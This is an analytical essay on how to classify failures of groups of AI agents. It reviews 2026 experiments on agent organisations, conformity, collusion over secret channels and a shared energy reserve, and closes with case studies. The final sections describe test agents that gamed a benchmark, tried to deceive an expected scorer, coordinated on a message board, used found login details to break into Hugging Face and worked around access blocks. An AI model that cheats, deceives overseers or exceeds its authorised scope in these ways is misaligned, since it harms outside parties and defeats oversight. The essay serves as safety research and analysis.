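Experts raised similar worries when commenting on other risks. One, rating misalignment, expected many small misalignments from a growing number of narrow AI systems rather than a single large one from a superintelligent system. Another, whose comment Saeri and colleagues filed under lack of transparency, asked who could audit hundreds of linked agents spread across the United States, Europe and Asia. A third gave the multi-agent category's number but called it "ineffective alignment of AI with human values and goals".

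Some comments cited problems that aren't specific to multi-agent systems. An expert on education raised the sector's vulnerability from "minimally" to "highly vulnerable" after reading what others had written. One reason was that agents can reinforce each other's mistakes in course materials, which is a multi-agent problem. But the expert also cited the sensitivity of student records and the uneven quality of schools' IT departments, which would matter just as much with a single AI system.

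The researchers selected only a few comments on each risk, so the comments can't show how many experts held each opinion. They do show that specialists given the same definition drew the category's boundaries differently. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their risks overlap or interact, although the taxonomy gave each a separate label. Their supplementary material describes the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive, but according to a footnote in the main text, its compilers assigned each risk to the most relevant category without treating the categories as exclusive.

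### Why single out interaction?

Like interaction between agents, speed and scale cut across accidents, misuse and structural risk. A fast trading program can lose money because of a bug, a fraud or a race between firms, but a fourth category for "fast failures" would be strange. Anyone who wants a category for interaction needs to explain how it differs from speed and scale.

One possible explanation is that some harms, such as collusion, can't exist without interaction, while speed and scale only make harms worse. But scale and speed are sometimes just as necessary. Two booking assistants can't fill every restaurant in a town, and the owner of the hoarding agents could have stepped in if the agents had changed their withdrawals monthly instead of daily.

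Testing provides a better reason for a separate category. A developer can measure an agent's speed and estimate how many copies it will sell on its own, but it can't learn how the agent will behave among other companies' agents by testing it alone. Harms that single-agent tests are bound to miss should have their own tests, and a separate heading in a taxonomy may remind people to run them. A second axis could also do this if everyone who recorded a risk had to note whether interaction between agents played a part.

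The "dangerous capabilities" category used by Saeri and colleagues is also a precedent for a category that ignores causes. It covers harms that could equally result from misuse, misalignment or an accident, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers harms that require a person to use AI as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Dangerous capabilities still came first in the severity ratings, so the overlap evidently didn't stop experts from finding the category meaningful.

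Overlap matters more when people combine the probabilities of different risks. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the 18 risks are different descriptions of one possible disaster, the chance is only 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the combined probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. A separate category for multi-agent failures adds to the overlap if many of its catastrophes also count as cyberattacks or loss of control.

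Treating interaction purely as a multiplier has the opposite fault. Suppose connecting a company's agents multiplies each existing risk by *m*. A risk that is zero when the agents work separately stays zero. Two pricing agents that never see each other's prices have no chance of colluding, so no multiplier can account for collusion that begins once they do. The total expected harm is therefore *mr* + *e*, where *r* is the expected harm from separate agents and *e* is the harm that exists only when they interact.

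Each approach can lead to a miscount. Say a company has 4 incidents a year while its agents work separately and 10 after it connects them. Of those 10, 7 are of the old kinds and 3 are new kinds that only interaction can produce. A strict multiplier view covers only familiar risks that have become worse, so it includes the 7 and leaves out the 3. A broad multi-agent category includes all 6 incidents that the connection added. If the company also lists the 7 under their usual headings, it counts 13 incidents, because the 3 additional incidents of the old kinds appear twice.

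Hammond and colleagues' scope rule avoids both errors, since it leaves the 7 familiar incidents under the old headings and puts only the other 3 under the new one. But it also obscures the connection's role in 3 of the 6 incidents it caused. A company designing new tests needs to know about the 3 incidents under the new heading, but one deciding whether to disconnect its agents needs to know about all 6.

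## Whether safe agents can make an unsafe group

Suppose a company tests every agent in a group, finds each one aligned and then connects them. Writers on multi-agent failures disagree about whether the group must then be aligned too. The claim that it must is called the composition of alignment. If the claim is true, every misaligned group contains at least one misaligned agent. An investigator could then trace each unintended group failure to a fault in some agent, and the accident category would be enough. If the claim is false, a group can fail even when all its members are sound, and a classification needs a category for causes outside the individual agents.

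When safe agents make an unsafe group, the cause could be the rules of interaction, such as who sees whose work and who has the final say. If somebody chose those rules, as a company does for its own agents, the failure may be an accident of the larger system. If nobody chose them, the failure is better evidence for a separate category. The cause could also be the incentives that the agents or their principals face, which would support classifying the failure as structural risk.

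Composition, the claim that aligned agents make a safe group, can also become true by definition. Großmann (2026) warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* against inferring misalignment from harmful outcomes. If any harm a group causes counts as proof that its members were misaligned, no experiment could refute composition. He compares the problem to negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted. Researchers who want to test composition therefore have to decide what counts as aligned before the agents interact.

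In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, the natural standard for each car is whether it follows the road rule it learned. Both specialised cars met that standard, yet they usually failed as a pair, while the original models rarely did. The cars had nothing to compete for, so the mismatch between their rules looks like the cause. But the two sets of simulations used different agents, and the extra training might also have made GPT-3.5 a worse driver in general. A better comparison would be a pair of cars that had both learned the American rule, because they would have the extra training without the mismatch.

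### When agents divide the work

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with "AI organisations" that run on the same model. These are groups of agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. For the main experiments, they treated any departure from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude as misalignment.

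Ten of the 12 tasks involved a consultancy whose agents emailed each other and produced a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had acted against companies. In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentioned that its most profitable customers included poorer households and minority communities who refinanced often and paid late fees. A single agent refused to help exploit these customers and proposed responsible lending instead. An organisation of agents suggested concentrating on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and planned documents to help the bank defend itself to regulators.

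The other two tasks were software projects. One team built a news recommender for a site where false stories attracted more views. Another wrote a policy for deciding which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better than single agents on business goals on average and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Some of that difference came from refusals, which earned perfect ethics scores, but it was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded them. Because an AI model did the grading, the researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations.

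The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering the proposal's purpose. Agents with broader roles objected by email, but their colleagues ignored the objections and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers also helped little. In one run of the news task, an agent that had designed a fairly balanced ranking algorithm approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation.

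This looks like a fault in the rules of interaction, which didn't require any agent to answer an objection. Differing incentives explain little, because the agents all worked for the same client. The task rewarded unethical solutions, but it did so for a single agent too. One company could redesign the whole organisation, so the case fits the accident view well.

Two further results make the diagnosis less certain. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations with 3 to 16 agents and different roles, hierarchies and connections. The gap didn't depend strongly on any of these choices, which is surprising if the rules were to blame, although all 90 organisations divided the work. They then replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics penalty for working as an organisation fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. Changing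 the agents nearly removed the failure, as one would expect if the fault lay in the agents.

Better agents closed the ethical gap between single agents and organisations in two of the three settings. In the news task, the gap stayed at about 0.142 because Opus 4.5 made both more ethical by the same amount.

The researchers found similarly large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4 but no consistent gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a group, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails or format them correctly. OpenAI didn't train its models on Anthropic's constitution, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's own published specification and found gaps in only some scenarios. Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic cases, a single agent's good behaviour doesn't persist in an organisation, and their evidence supports that.

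Someone who thinks that aligned agents make an aligned group can reply that Opus 4.1 was never fully aligned, and that it tended to overlook ethics when it had a narrow job, a flaw that tests on whole tasks missed. That is plausible for an agent that knew what the proposal was for. But even a perfectly aligned agent has no reason to object if it is only asked for average incomes by area. The fault then lies with whoever divided the work, which could be the manager agent or the people who designed the organisation.

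### When agents see each other's answers

Agents that all do the same job can also change each other's behaviour. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same language model, that chose between two opinions. They tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. At each step the program picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked for its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

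One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved towards self-identification if they began evenly split. When 35 agents began on the side of biological sex and 15 on the other, some runs ended near agreement on one opinion and some on the other. When the split was 45 to 5, almost every run ended with biological sex classification.

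To explain this, De Marzo and colleagues measured how likely one agent is to choose opinion A when it sees a given majority. They describe the state of the group by *m*, the number of agents who hold A minus the number who hold B, divided by the size of the group. The probability fits the curve

*P*(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

Here *β* is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own bias towards A. If *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only about 6% of the time when 90% of them hold B. That is less than the 10% who already hold A, so the group moves further towards B and stays there.

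With a stronger bias of 0.3, the corresponding figures are 77% and 12%. Support for A now grows, and the group drifts back to the opinion its members prefer. In general, a group can settle where *m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]. If *β* is 2, a majority against the agents' bias can last only when *h* is below about 0.27.

Gemma could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemini on 60% and ChatGPT on 30%. Other combinations were safe. Gemma always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", and Llama 3.1 8B always returned to its preferred side of the gender question.

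De Marzo and colleagues call an agent aligned if it follows its own default opinion. This is a weak sense of the word, because a model's default may be wrong and the majority may be right. The experiment shows that a group can abandon what each member would say alone, but not that a group of agents with good values can do harm.

The result also gives some support to people who trace group failures to single agents. The agents' preferences did not carry over to the group, but a curve describing how one agent responds to majorities predicted what the group would do. A developer could measure that curve by showing a single agent invented majorities. Too much conformity would then be a defect in the model, and the resulting failure an accident. Someone who blames the rules can point out that hiding the other agents' opinions would also have prevented the failure. Either reducing conformity or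 hiding opinions would have been enough, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model or the rules were at fault.

An attacker can also exploit conformity. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept its new opinion on the gender question after they had gone, but on the energy question even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. An attacker who did this would be misusing the system, although the agents would influence each other exactly as they do without an attacker. De Marzo and colleagues say that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group, but in this example the stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group.

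The order in which agents see each other's answers can also matter. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications. In each run all four used the same model, but their prompts gave them the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. The researchers changed only the order of the agents. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision.

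| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives narrower ranges for the small model and for 70-billion-parameter models, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the models, prompts and applications were the same in every order, so it is hard to blame any one agent for the differences. The agents also had nothing to gain from each other's decisions. The lender that sets up such a system chooses the order, so an unfair result would be an accident of the lender's system, or negligence if the lender never tried another order.

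Bajaj and colleagues argue that safety depends on the pattern of interaction and not on the size or alignment of the models. Their own results don't fully support this. Approval rates spanned 59 percentage points for the small Llama model and about 22 for the large one, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. The larger models were worse at correcting errors, though. In a chain, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none of each other's errors, while the small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20%.

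The researchers also tried a design in which the four agents worked separately and a fifth, acting as a judge, combined their recommendations, so order could no longer affect the result. With the small Llama model, the judge approved 98.3% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With the large one, it approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. The same design worked tolerably with the large model but made the small one useless for judging risk, which suggests that the fault lay in the combination of model and design.

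In *Colosseum* (2026), Nakamura and colleagues study collusion in a team of agents that are all supposed to maximise one shared score. They compare the team's performance with a cooperative baseline, examine both what the agents write and what they do, and test how the agents behave when they have a secret channel. According to Großmann's summary, private communication can lead agents to pursue conflicting goals and lower the team's performance, even if nobody has told them to collude. He adds that agents that discuss colluding don't always do so.

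The agents share a score, which gives them no obvious reason to work against the team, so the incentives that the researchers set explain little of the failure. The secret channel is a reason to blame the rules, since whoever runs the team can remove it, but the channel only creates an opportunity. An agent that uses it to undermine the team's goal is arguably misaligned itself, which would make the failure an ordinary accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. The difference between talk and action also matters, because an auditor who read only the messages would report failures that never happened.

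### When agents draw on the same supply

The experiment that looks most like structural risk is a laboratory version of the shared pool. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents manage electricity for four households that shared an energy reserve. Each household produced a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours by day and needed 10 at night, which left each one 2.75 short and the group 11 short. Agents could put some of their daytime surplus into the reserve. To cover the shortage, they could draw on the reserve, switch off some appliances, or buy more expensive electricity from the grid.

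The reserve started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest. In the main conditions, the researchers changed only how fast it refilled, with a maximum of 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round. In the prompt, they told each agent to maintain its own household's supply throughout the run. They warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for everyone, but didn't ask the agents to protect the reserve or cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

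Each group consisted of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each model completed ten runs of 24 rounds per condition, for a total of 180 runs including two additional conditions. All three models kept the reserve at or very near half full when it could refill at least as fast as the group needed, but ran it down when it couldn't. At the slowest refill speed, 29 of the 30 runs practically emptied it. More than 93% of the electricity the households then had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the run, so the agents faced the consequences of their own earlier choices.

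They could have avoided this. At the slowest speed, the group needed only about 1.8 kilowatt-hours a round more than the reserve could replace, or less than half a kilowatt-hour per household. The researchers also calculated that a planner choosing for all four households from the same options could have kept the reserve at its most productive level.

Each agent looked after one household and shared the damage with three others, which gave it an incentive to overuse the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also estimated what purely self-interested players would do under the same incentives. Such players would preserve the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now, but at 90% they would deplete it about as badly as the AI agents did. These estimates are approximate because they assume that players stick to fixed strategies. Still, they suggest that more patient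 selfish agents could have avoided the problem, which weakens the structural reading.

The counterfactual test also weakens it, at least if the other households' behaviour stays fixed. Three households drawing 2.75 kilowatt-hours each take 8.25 a round, which is less than even the slowest-refilling reserve can replace. One household could therefore have saved the supply for the others by giving up its own share early enough.

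The agents may have been bad at planning. At the slowest speed, letting Gemini reason for longer cut the reserve's average shortfall below its half-full level from about 46% to 10%, but more reasoning produced no clear change for GPT or Grok. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion a system-level alignment failure, but they accept that poor planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews itself or a failure to coordinate could each have caused it. Each agent was instructed to keep its own household supplied throughout the run, so the agents may have failed individually as well as together. If they did, much of the case would count as an accident.

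### Whether alignment has to start again at each level

Großmann cites all of these studies, except the driving and energy experiments, to argue that alignment doesn't compose. If a model's alignment is supposed to justify deploying it, he says, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. Some researchers respond by proposing a separate standard of alignment for groups. Großmann thinks the need for a second standard shows that the assurance about the model has not carried over to the group.

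Großmann expects the same thing to happen one level higher, when an aligned group meets people, institutions and changing incentives. A group of agents might make it so easy for citizens to write honest and lawful applications that a public office can no longer read them all. This could happen even if neither the agents nor the group misbehaved. He concludes that developers have to re-establish alignment at each level of organisation.

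But he cautions that the studies use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. He still thinks they show that safety training, individual preferences and shared objectives don't necessarily lead to good collective behaviour.

The caveat matters for classification because Composition is a claim about groups in which every agent is aligned, so a failure among imperfect agents can't refute it. A defender can always reply that better agents would have done better, and the results for Opus 4.5 make that reply fairly credible.

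However, perfect agents may never exist, and Großmann argues elsewhere in the paper that nobody could certify them across open-ended conditions. The claim that matters to a company is the weaker one that agents which pass their individual tests will form a group that also passes. Shen and colleagues' results are good evidence against it, because Opus 4.1 did well alone and badly in an organisation by the same ethical standard. Still, "re-establish" is too strong for the evidence, because the Gemma groups kept their preference for renewable energy and the households preserved the reserve when it refilled fast enough. Developers have to check groups separately, but a group will sometimes pass without further work.

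Another way to make composition hold is to require more of each agent. Großmann discusses a proposal by Krakovna and colleagues to design agents that avoid harmful side effects by preserving the ability to carry out future tasks. He thinks this can work in controlled settings but is much harder in an open society. Such agents might well have spared the energy reserve. The design would help less with the two cars, because a driver who cares deeply about the ambulance can still pull over to the wrong side. If alignment required each agent to know every other agent's conventions, a developer could no longer check it by examining one agent alone.

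### The same agents, alone and together

A better experiment would test the same agents alone and together, changing only whether they interact. Each agent would first do its own job alone, with the same model, prompt, information and standard of success as in the group. If an agent fails alone in essentially the same way as in the group, the fault is in the agent and the failure isn't a multi-agent one. If all the agents pass alone but fail together, aligning each agent, in the sense tested, was not enough to align the group.

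Researchers could add a step between individual and group tests, in which a single agent receives recorded or invented messages from other agents. An agent that fails at this step has a weakness that a better individual test would have caught. If it handles the messages well but the live group still fails, the problem probably depends on how the agents keep reacting to each other.

To separate the effects of rules from those of incentives, the researchers would then change one rule while keeping the agents and their goals fixed, and afterwards change what each agent stood to gain while keeping the rules fixed. The table lists suggested comparisons for the experiments described above.

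| Experiment | One agent alone | Same agents, different interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues, driving | Each trained car meets an ambulance on an otherwise empty road. | The cars tell each other which way they will pull over. |
| Shen and colleagues | An agent receives one narrow subtask and no colleagues. | Someone has to answer every ethical objection before the proposal goes out. |
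| De Marzo and colleagues | An agent sees invented majorities. | Agents answer without seeing the others' opinions. |
| Bajaj and colleagues | Each role decides every application by itself. | All four roles decide separately and take a simple vote. |
| *Colosseum* | An agent receives a scripted invitation to collude. | The team works without the secret channel. |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | One household has a reserve a quarter of the size. | The households can discuss their withdrawals. |

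Some of this work has already been done. De Marzo and colleagues measured how one agent responds to different majorities, and Bajaj and colleagues report that the four roles' approval rates were much closer together when each worked alone. The energy study lacks a test of a lone household, which would be especially informative. The household would need 2.75 kilowatt-hours a round from a private reserve that could replace at most about 2.3. If its agent drained that reserve too, neighbours could not explain the result. If it preserved the private reserve but drained the shared one, the explanation would have to involve the sharing.

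In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar method for studying groups of agents in general. Researchers would change one feature of the interaction at a time, such as turn order, memory or which outputs each agent can see. If the collective pattern changes, that feature is probably part of the cause, and if not, the cause is more likely to lie elsewhere.

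They distinguish four levels at which risks can arise:

- At the *single-agent* level, the risk comes from one agent and its tools or surroundings, as when an agent schemes against its developer.
- At the *micro* level, it comes from local rules of interaction, as when behaviour drifts while agents respond to each other.
- At the *meso* level, it comes from the make-up of groups and networks, as when agents form coalitions.
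- At the *macro* level, it concerns a whole population, as when an error cascades through it.

The accident category in its original form best fits the single-agent level, while the other three levels concern interaction. Pierucci and colleagues treat incentives, like institutional rules and the shape of the network, as a condition that influences what agents do to each other locally, not as a separate level. Someone who accepts the scheme could therefore still call a failure structural if changing the incentives made the harmful pattern disappear.

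An experiment with a simulated news feed shows why changing one feature at a time is useful. Agents browsed 48 items, reshuffled each time, and chose which ones to endorse. In some conditions they could see how many endorsements an item already had. The agents endorsed almost only items in the first few positions. Visible endorsements made a difference only among those items, and a large number had no more effect than a small one.

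If many agents see the same ranking and each prefers the top of the page, they may all pick the same story without influencing each other. An observer could easily mistake this for imitation. The failure would be one agent's habit repeated many times, so it wouldn't count as multi-agent under Hammond and colleagues' scope rule. It would become misuse if someone manipulated the ranking to direct the agents' attention, which Pierucci and colleagues regard as a realistic attack.

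They also insist that researchers compare any mechanism they find in a simulation with evidence from deployed systems. Causes are much harder to separate in deployed systems, because model differences, platform features, human intervention and timing can all contribute to the same event.

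## How the views classify real incidents

Each view's classification of an incident depends on what investigators could establish afterwards, and sometimes they could not establish the most important fact. Four cases cover the main possibilities: a crash among trading programs, petrol stations with pricing software, AI agents that broke out of a test, and spies who used AI agents to break into organisations. The programs in the first two cases are much simpler than current AI agents, but economists have had longer to study them.

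### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down about 4% for the day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

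They traced the fall to an investment firm that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The firm's program counted all of this trading as volume and sold faster, although few other buyers had appeared.

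An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices there steadied. But the trouble had already spread to individual shares, which many firms had stopped trading. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% higher or lower than moments earlier, some at a penny a share.

Supporters of the structural view can point out that every program followed its owner's instructions and that the owners had ordinary commercial reasons for them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared that day's trading records with those of the previous three days and found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This pattern had been harmless earlier in the week, but it helped to drive the crash.

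However, the official account doesn't fit the counterfactual test well. The same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and with attention to price. If it had done so again, the crash would probably not have happened that afternoon. Anyone who still calls the crash structural has to argue that another large order would eventually have had the same effect. That is plausible, since traders were already nervous about European government debt, but the regulators' reconstruction of one afternoon can't prove it.

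The accident view fits the futures market well, where one operator's rules applied to everyone. A five-second pause was enough to break what Perrow would have called tight coupling. The shares, however, traded on several competing exchanges, which at that time had no common rule for halting a single share. If the test is whether one effective set of rules binds the parties, the crash began as an accident and became more structural as it spread.

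Misuse became a possible explanation in 2015, when US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same futures market. His program placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them, which made it look as though many people wanted to sell. The authorities said this had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing.

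Sarao's plea establishes that he manipulated the market but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, judged it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused it, and found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. Even if Sarao did contribute, orders that he meant to cancel could do harm only if other traders and their programs reacted to them. People who think that multi-agent failures cut across the three categories can accept that one firm was careless, one trader was dishonest, and many others responded to ordinary incentives, without having to choose a single category for the crash.

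### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The second case, pricing software at German petrol stations, developed more slowly than the first. The stations have to report every price change to the Federal Cartel Office, so economists had an unusually complete record of prices when the software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to test whether the software affected margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

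They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to its rivals. Because stations that buy the software may differ from others in ways that affect their margins, the researchers used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict which of its stations would adopt it.

Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations adopted. In a 2020 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that margins rose by an average of 9% at stations with competitors. In two-station markets, they found no change when only one station adopted and a 28% increase when both did.

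This is the best real evidence for giving multi-agent failures their own category. Stations without competitors are a natural test of an agent working alone, and the software did no measurable harm to customers there. The harm occurred only where at least two programs could react to each other, so an inspector who tested the software at an isolated station would have found nothing wrong.

Taken literally, the counterfactual test again gives the odd answer that the failure wasn't structural, because margins would presumably not have risen if either owner in a two-station market had gone without the software. Retraining either car would likewise have cleared the road in the driving experiment, but the cars' owners would have welcomed that change, whereas a petrol station that gives up the software also gives up its higher margin. The stations' incentives keep margins high, which is what most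 people mean by a structural problem.

"Accident" fits badly for the same reason. The owners may not have planned to charge more, but they had little reason to object once it happened. Whether any of them committed misuse depends on why they bought the software, and price records don't show whether an owner wanted to save staff time or hoped to avoid a price war.

It is also unclear how the programs came to keep prices high. In the 2020 version, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the programs. The researchers thought this might mean that the algorithms had gradually learned not to undercut each other. The delay is also compatible with people adjusting the settings, or with one supplier selling similar software to competing stations. If a supplier had designed its product to soften competition among its customers, the case would look much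 more like misuse by that supplier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of their behaviour. Two METR employees wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI released its own technical report the same day in August.

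The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

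On 8 July, agents given impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for each other through an internal service for installing software. METR found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

The agents took four hours to develop a universal cheat, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. With it, they could produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so most of their joint work was an attempt to fool that scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

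Instead, they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and many treated private data on Hugging Face as a possible source of clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details on the internet and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, according to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access to parts of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

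It took time to rule out misuse. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face first told the police about an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", without knowing who had launched it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had not acted with malicious intent. The evidence on Hugging Face's own machines had not changed, but the classification depended on who had started the agents and why, which Hugging Face could not see. Hugging Face had also described a single agent, when hundreds were involved.

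### One model in many copies

The attack was an accident by the original definition, because AI systems behaved in ways their makers did not intend. METR calls it a misalignment incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*.

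Großmann, who cites METR's label, observes that METR and OpenAI apply it to unauthorised or deceptive behaviour, whether or not that behaviour does any harm. His own complaint about judging alignment by results therefore does not apply to the label. The instructions for each task had stated in advance which weakness the agent could use, and breaking into another company plainly went beyond that. But the label does not specify whether the fault lay in each agent or in the group.

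One possibility is that a single model was misaligned and OpenAI ran it many times. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, running without its usual safeguards. If so, the attack was one defect repeated 700 times, and much of it falls outside the definition of a multi-agent failure.

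Some of the evidence supports this. Agents were looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, and that search led them to the message board. In May, an agent in a training run could not reach the files it needed, so it tried on its own to get around the block on internet access. Another, also acting alone, used somebody else's exposed login details to search Hugging Face for a missing file.

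The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI has not published how many copies of each model it launched. If 95% of the agents in the test ran on the internal model, that model was no more likely to join the attack than GPT-5.6 Sol was. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the message board. Many probably had tasks they could solve, or never looked closely at the shared service, so the behaviour seems to have depended on an agent's situation as well as its model.

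On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the same service at OpenAI. This was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but it means that retraining only the earlier agents' model would not have removed the danger.

### What the agents' peers contributed

The rival explanation is that the agents led each other into the attack. METR quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent seems to be following its peers, but this is only one agent's reasoning, and the first reason it gives is that the task is impossible.

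The investigators had good evidence of what the agents did. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and could trace nearly all the messages in a random sample to the agents that wrote them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Agents also followed each other's instructions. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

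We can only infer why each agent joined. METR used AI agents to label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. The table lists the most common motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
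| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Between 25 and 46 of the agents therefore had at least one of the two motives that directly involve other agents, depending on how much the groups overlap. Nearly all of them had a reason that could also have motivated an agent working alone. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and it warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

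None of the labels measures conformity itself. An agent may join because others are doing so, because another agent told it to, or because it wants to help, and only the first reason resembles the experiments in which agents drifted towards the majority opinion. The timing is also ambiguous. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, but agents that saw the news may have been imitating each other, or each may have concluded separately that the attack had become worthwhile.

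The clearest evidence that one agent influenced another involves a harmless act, creating a personal mailbox on the board. Two agents seem to have come up with this independently. Later, another agent inspected a third agent's mailbox, called it a new convention in its reasoning and made its own. METR could distinguish copying from independent invention because it could see what the agent had just read. A similar analysis of the decision to attack would be far more informative than a list of motives.

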